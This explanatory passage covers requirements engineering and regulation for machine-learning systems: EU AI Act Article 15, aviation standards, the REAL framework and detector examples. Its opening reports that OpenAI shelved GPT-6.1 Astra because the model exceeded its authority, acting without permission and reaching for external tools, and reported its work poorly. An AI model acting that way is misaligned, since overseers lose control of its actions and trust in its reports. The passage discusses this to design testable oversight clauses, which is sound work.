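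Tests of this kind later led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to introduce in ChatGPT and Codex in October. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, or tried to use external tools when that could be unsafe.

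The decision shows that a release standard can stop a launch even when the product is nearly ready, but the standard itself is harder to assess. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper didn't name them, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model broke a limit that OpenAI had set in advance or whether managers judged the results afterwards.

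GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved in one respect: it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A requirement on only one of these would reward the wrong agent, since an agent that always asks never exceeds its authority, and one that never asks seldom stops early. A clause could limit both errors:

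> When a task's next step needs permission, the agent shall stop and ask before taking it in more than 99% of such tasks. Of the tasks it has authority to finish, the agent shall finish more than 90% without asking an unnecessary question. Its final report shall list every file it changed, every message it sent and every outside service it used, and shall match the action log in more than 99% of tasks.

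The percentages are invented, and each needs its own sample and decision rule. Before the test, the testers also have to write down which steps need permission. The last sentence reduces much of the concern about deception to a comparison that ordinary software can make, as long as the agent can't alter the log.

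## Checking the finished requirements against each other, the law and standards

A set of requirements can have gaps and contradictions even if each requirement is verifiable. An assessor from outside the development team should therefore review all the requirements together before acceptance testing begins. The table shows part of such a review for the runway detector, with invented requirements and findings.

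| System requirement | Model or data requirement | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the runway outline in daylight and at dusk | Training and test images shall come from daylight approaches | Inspection of the image records | Nothing covers dusk |
| Show the outline within 200 ms | The model shall take at most 120 ms per image | Timing test on the aircraft's computer | Conflicts with other time limits |
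| Withhold the outline if the lens is dirty | The monitor shall raise an alarm if dirt covers at least 20% of the lens | 59 approaches with a dirty lens | Complete |
| Never show a runway corner outside the image | Every corner shall lie inside the image | None | Needs a run-time check or a proof |
| None | The runway shall be at least 12 pixels wide in the image | Measurement of the test images | Derived, but the safety engineers don't know about it |

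The assessor reads from left to right to find system requirements that no model or data requirement covers, such as the one for dusk, and from right to left to find requirements without a parent, such as the 12-pixel minimum. Suppose the camera covers 60 degrees with 1,920 pixels, and the designers halve the horizontal resolution to save computing time. A runway 30 metres wide would then span 12 pixels only once the aircraft was within 2.1 km of the threshold, but the detector has to work from 3 km. At 70 metres per second, the pilots would see the outline 13 seconds later than planned. The safety engineers would have to decide whether that delay is acceptable.

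The evidence will differ from clause to clause. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks for aviation, cites a literature review that found no single certification method sufficient at every level of criticality. Proofs, run-time monitors and architectural limits each covered only some of the objectives.

### Limits that conflict only in combination

Comparing requirements in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose the outline must appear within 200 ms, and the camera may take 30 ms, the model 120 ms, the monitor 40 ms and the display 30 ms. No two of these requirements conflict, and each component can pass its own test. But the four component limits add up to 220 ms, so the outline can appear 20 ms too late.

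Error rates can conflict in the same way. If a pedestrian braking system may fail in at most 7% of encounters, and its monitor may wrongly reject the pedestrian in 5%, the detector may fail in at most 2%. If the detector's requirement also allows 7%, the two component requirements together allow failures in up to 12% of encounters.

A simple check is to write down one realistic set of results, for one frozen model, that would meet every limit. If nobody can, the requirements conflict.

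### After retraining

Results for the old model don't carry over to a retrained one, so the testers need new test cases and a verifier has to repeat every proof. Engineers also have to recheck confidence thresholds, because a threshold that suited the old model may reject too much with the new one. For each clause, the assessor should find a record of the model version, the data version and the date of the last test, because passes from different versions don't show that any single version meets the requirements.

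Aviation standards such as DO-178C call for documents at fixed stages, whereas developers improve learned models by repeated training. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that a broad survey described this mismatch as a central obstacle to using AI in aviation. Developers can still retrain a model as often as they like before acceptance testing, as long as they freeze the version to be tested.

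### REAL: revising requirements after failures

A failure in testing may come from a fault in the requirements instead of the model. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a framework called REAL for finding such faults. It starts from an established formula in requirements engineering:

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

If the assumptions about the surroundings (*D*) hold and the system behaves as specified (*S*), the system meets the requirements of the people affected (*R*). For an automatic braking system that detects pedestrians, *D* could include "the pedestrian is visible", *S* could include "the car brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian" and *R* could include "the car avoids pedestrians".

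Engineers first draw a goal model, a diagram that divides a goal such as safe crossing into smaller goals and assigns each to a component. They then search a simulator for scenarios in which the system breaks a requirement. They don't count failures outside the intended domain against the system, but such failures may show that the domain's limits are not stated clearly enough. They group the remaining failures and look for the obstacle behind each group, meaning a condition that prevents the system from reaching a goal, such as "the pedestrian is too small in the image". Finally, they change the data, the model, the rest of the system, or the requirements and assumptions, and repeat the search.

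Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on a simulated car with YOLOv5s, the same small detector that SMIRK uses. The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger braking. The table shows the results of four repairs.

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger network | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55 and the time per image from 5.62 to 7.22 ms; the car still braked too late at short distances |
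| Retraining with 50 examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
| Retraining with 1,000 examples of children | In clear weather, collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0%; in fog, successful braking rose from 0% to 100% |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

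Bennaceur and colleagues blame the late braking on the larger network's extra processing time. That seems unlikely, because the difference is 1.6 ms, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres. They also conclude that a repair takes coordinated changes at several levels, yet retraining with more examples of children was enough to prevent the collisions with children. Gentle braking helped to solve the remaining problems with clothing.

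The samples are small, so even if the 25 runs were a random sample, 2 collisions would show with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below about 23%. Braking at 30% confidence probably also causes more needless braking, as an earlier change to the thresholds did, but Bennaceur and colleagues don't report how often. They acknowledge that no outside stakeholders took part, that they didn't compare REAL with another process, and that the cycle of repairs may never end.

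REAL is still useful to an assessor because it records why a requirement changed. But a team can turn a failure into a pass by rewriting the requirement. For example, if the team excludes fog from the domain, the detector's score improves, but people will still drive in fog. The assessor should accept such a change only if the safety engineers have reconsidered the hazard, the system has a fallback for fog, and testers have repeated the test with new cases.

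### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Such systems include those for employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and some inside products such as medical devices. The table quotes the main duties from the European Commission's *Article 15*.

| Paragraph | Duty | What the provider still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", with consistent performance "throughout their lifecycle" | The levels, and when to retest |
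| 3 | The levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics "shall be declared in the accompanying instructions of use" | The metric, the population and the confidence level |
| 4 | "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" | Which faults to test and what fallback to use |
| 5 | "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" | The threat model and the limit |

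Paragraph 5 calls for measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples, which it defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

The article sets no numbers. Paragraph 2 only tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Some of the wording is also unverifiable, because no test can show that a system is "as resilient as possible". The provider has to turn these duties into clauses of its own. For a model that detects pneumonia, the declaration of accuracy could read:

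> In adults X-rayed at the hospitals listed below, the model finds at least 90% of pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm in at most 8% of patients without pneumonia. Independent testers established each figure with 95% confidence, using patients whose X-rays the developers had never seen.

The figures are invented.

Machine learning researchers usually treat resistance to adversarial examples as part of robustness, but the EU AI Act puts it under cybersecurity. A provider who checks only the robustness rules could therefore overlook the duty to deal with attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) interprets both terms as resilience against disruptions to performance and identifies shortcomings in the provisions.

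These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the AI Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), delayed them. The National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products such as the pneumonia detector. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines first.

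### The harmonised standards

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited one in the Official Journal, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, each cited standard will have an annex linking its clauses to the Act.

Four of the standards matter most for the requirements discussed here:

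- prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists it as a project whose comment period closed on 6 January 2026. Spain's AI supervision agency, in AESIA's *Robustness guideline* (2025), expects it to become the basic standard for assessing both qualities.
- prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that it went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027.
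- prEN 18228 covers risk management. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the draft that went out for comment in May 2026.
- EN 18286 covers quality management. It is already on the list of published standards in Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists it as not harmonised.

Providers therefore can't yet rely on a harmonised standard for accuracy, robustness or resistance to attack. Certification schemes could fill part of the gap, but Schweighofer and colleagues think few practical ones exist. In October 2025, the standards bodies decided to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says a standard can skip the formal vote if the consultation goes well. If it does skip the vote, comments from the consultation have to wait for the next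 version, so a request for a clearer test method might not affect the first version.

The finished standards may not supply error rates either. The Serbian institute's entry describes the requirements in prEN 18229 as high-level and horizontal, meaning they apply across many fields. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that a robustness requirement needs test suites, fault models (descriptions of what can go wrong) and documented, reproducible acceptance criteria. A provider can write these now and link them to the standard's clauses later.

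### Aviation's draft standard

EUROCAE and SAE International, two standards organisations, are developing an aviation standard for learned models, ED-324/ARP6983, through a joint committee they set up in 2019. Their presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the seventh draft as it stood in August 2025.

The draft introduces the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Applicants treat it as a single unit for assurance. For the runway detector, it would include the network and the software that shrinks the camera images. Conventional system and safety processes apply up to the boundary of this unit, and the new process applies inside it. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the new process first covers the design and validation of the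 model, then its implementation and verification on the target hardware.

The presentation calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Applicants therefore have to state how well the model must perform and which errors the system can accept, as they would in a tolerance clause. The presentation also says that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, though for a learned model "correct" can only mean that it meets its limits.

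A model can meet an overall threshold while most of its errors affect one group, as with SMIRK's road worker, so "synonymous" is too strong. The thresholds establish safety only if they cover the relevant groups and hazards and the rest of the system can handle the remaining errors.

The first issue of the standard will apply only to supervised, non-adaptive models, which learn from examples with known answers and whose parameters don't change in service. Applicants also can't use it for functions above assurance level C, the middle of the five levels. It would therefore exclude an automatic landing system that relied on the runway detector alone, because the system's failure could be catastrophic.

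The first issue of the standard also does not cover information security, so an applicant could meet every objective in it without writing a clause about a printed panel beside the runway. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on security, but the applicant should write the adversarial clause now because the hazard exists regardless of what the standard covers.

ED-324/ARP6983 is not yet published. In August 2025, the committee was aiming for June 2026 and still had about 1,800 comments from its first ballot to address. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The target for the accompanying use cases is 30 June 2027, so applicants may have to use the standard for six months without them.

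### EASA's proposals

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing rules that applicants could meet by following such a standard. Its notice of proposed amendment NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that could apply across aviation. EASA's page for the notice describes it as a response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says a second notice will link this general framework to existing aviation regulations. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the agency planned to issue the second notice in 2026.

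On 3 June 2026, the agency also published the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. Advanced automation includes operations with no person present, where engineers can't rely on a pilot to take over.

For a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) summarised the evidence that authorities should expect. Its robustness objective is for applicants to verify that the model performs its intended function "at an appropriate level of performance" and has the necessary generalisation and robustness properties. The evidence should cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and applicants should link it to the safety assessment. The summary doesn't specify an error rate, the size of input changes or the number of attacks.

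EASA does include attacks in its wider framework, through a section on information security for machine learning in its March 2024 concept paper (Issue 02), although it says the paper isn't "definitive or detailed guidance". Applicants who use the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 will therefore also need to read the agency's security material.

The September summary also affects the tools that engineers use to check requirements. If people independently verify everything an AI-based tool produces, the tool may not need qualification. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the agency wants qualification in proportion to the risk. This would matter to a team that used a language model to grade test results or link requirements to tests.

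### Who should set the numbers?

Article 15, the aviation draft and EASA's summary all leave the numerical limits for a model to the applicant. This is sensible because the acceptable error rate depends on the rest of the system. Suppose a regulator required every pedestrian camera to miss at most 1% of pedestrians. One car has a camera that misses 5%, but its radar catches nine out of ten of those, so the car misses 0.5%. Another car has no radar, and its camera misses 1%. The rule would ban the first car and permit the second, although the second misses twice as many people.

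Fixed minimums can also become outdated. Robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ranking rose so much between 2018 and 2024 that a minimum based on the early results would now be far below what developers can achieve. But a high minimum for robustness could force a manufacturer to accept more errors on ordinary inputs.

The case for fixed minimums is that applicants have a commercial interest in choosing limits their models already meet. The word "appropriate" gives an assessor little basis for rejecting such a limit. Checks without numbers can also be weak. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance guide, *Article 15*, includes a yes/no question on whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and a provider whose system is wrong in 20% of cases could truthfully answer yes.

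Regulators should instead set the acceptable level of harm and the test rules, and leave applicants to derive the model's limits. Civil aviation regulators already limit catastrophic failures this way, without prescribing each component's error rate. For learned models, regulators could also require 95% confidence, independent testers, test cases drawn after training and a separate result for each relevant group. These rules would apply equally to cars with and without radar.

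Applicants would then have to publish or submit the calculation that derives the model's limit from the acceptable harm. An assessor could challenge a step, such as the assumption that the radar catches nine out of ten pedestrians the model misses, and ask for the test results behind it. Fixed minimums for the model make sense for products with the same task, surroundings and fallback, provided regulators revise them regularly and still require a limit derived from the hazard.
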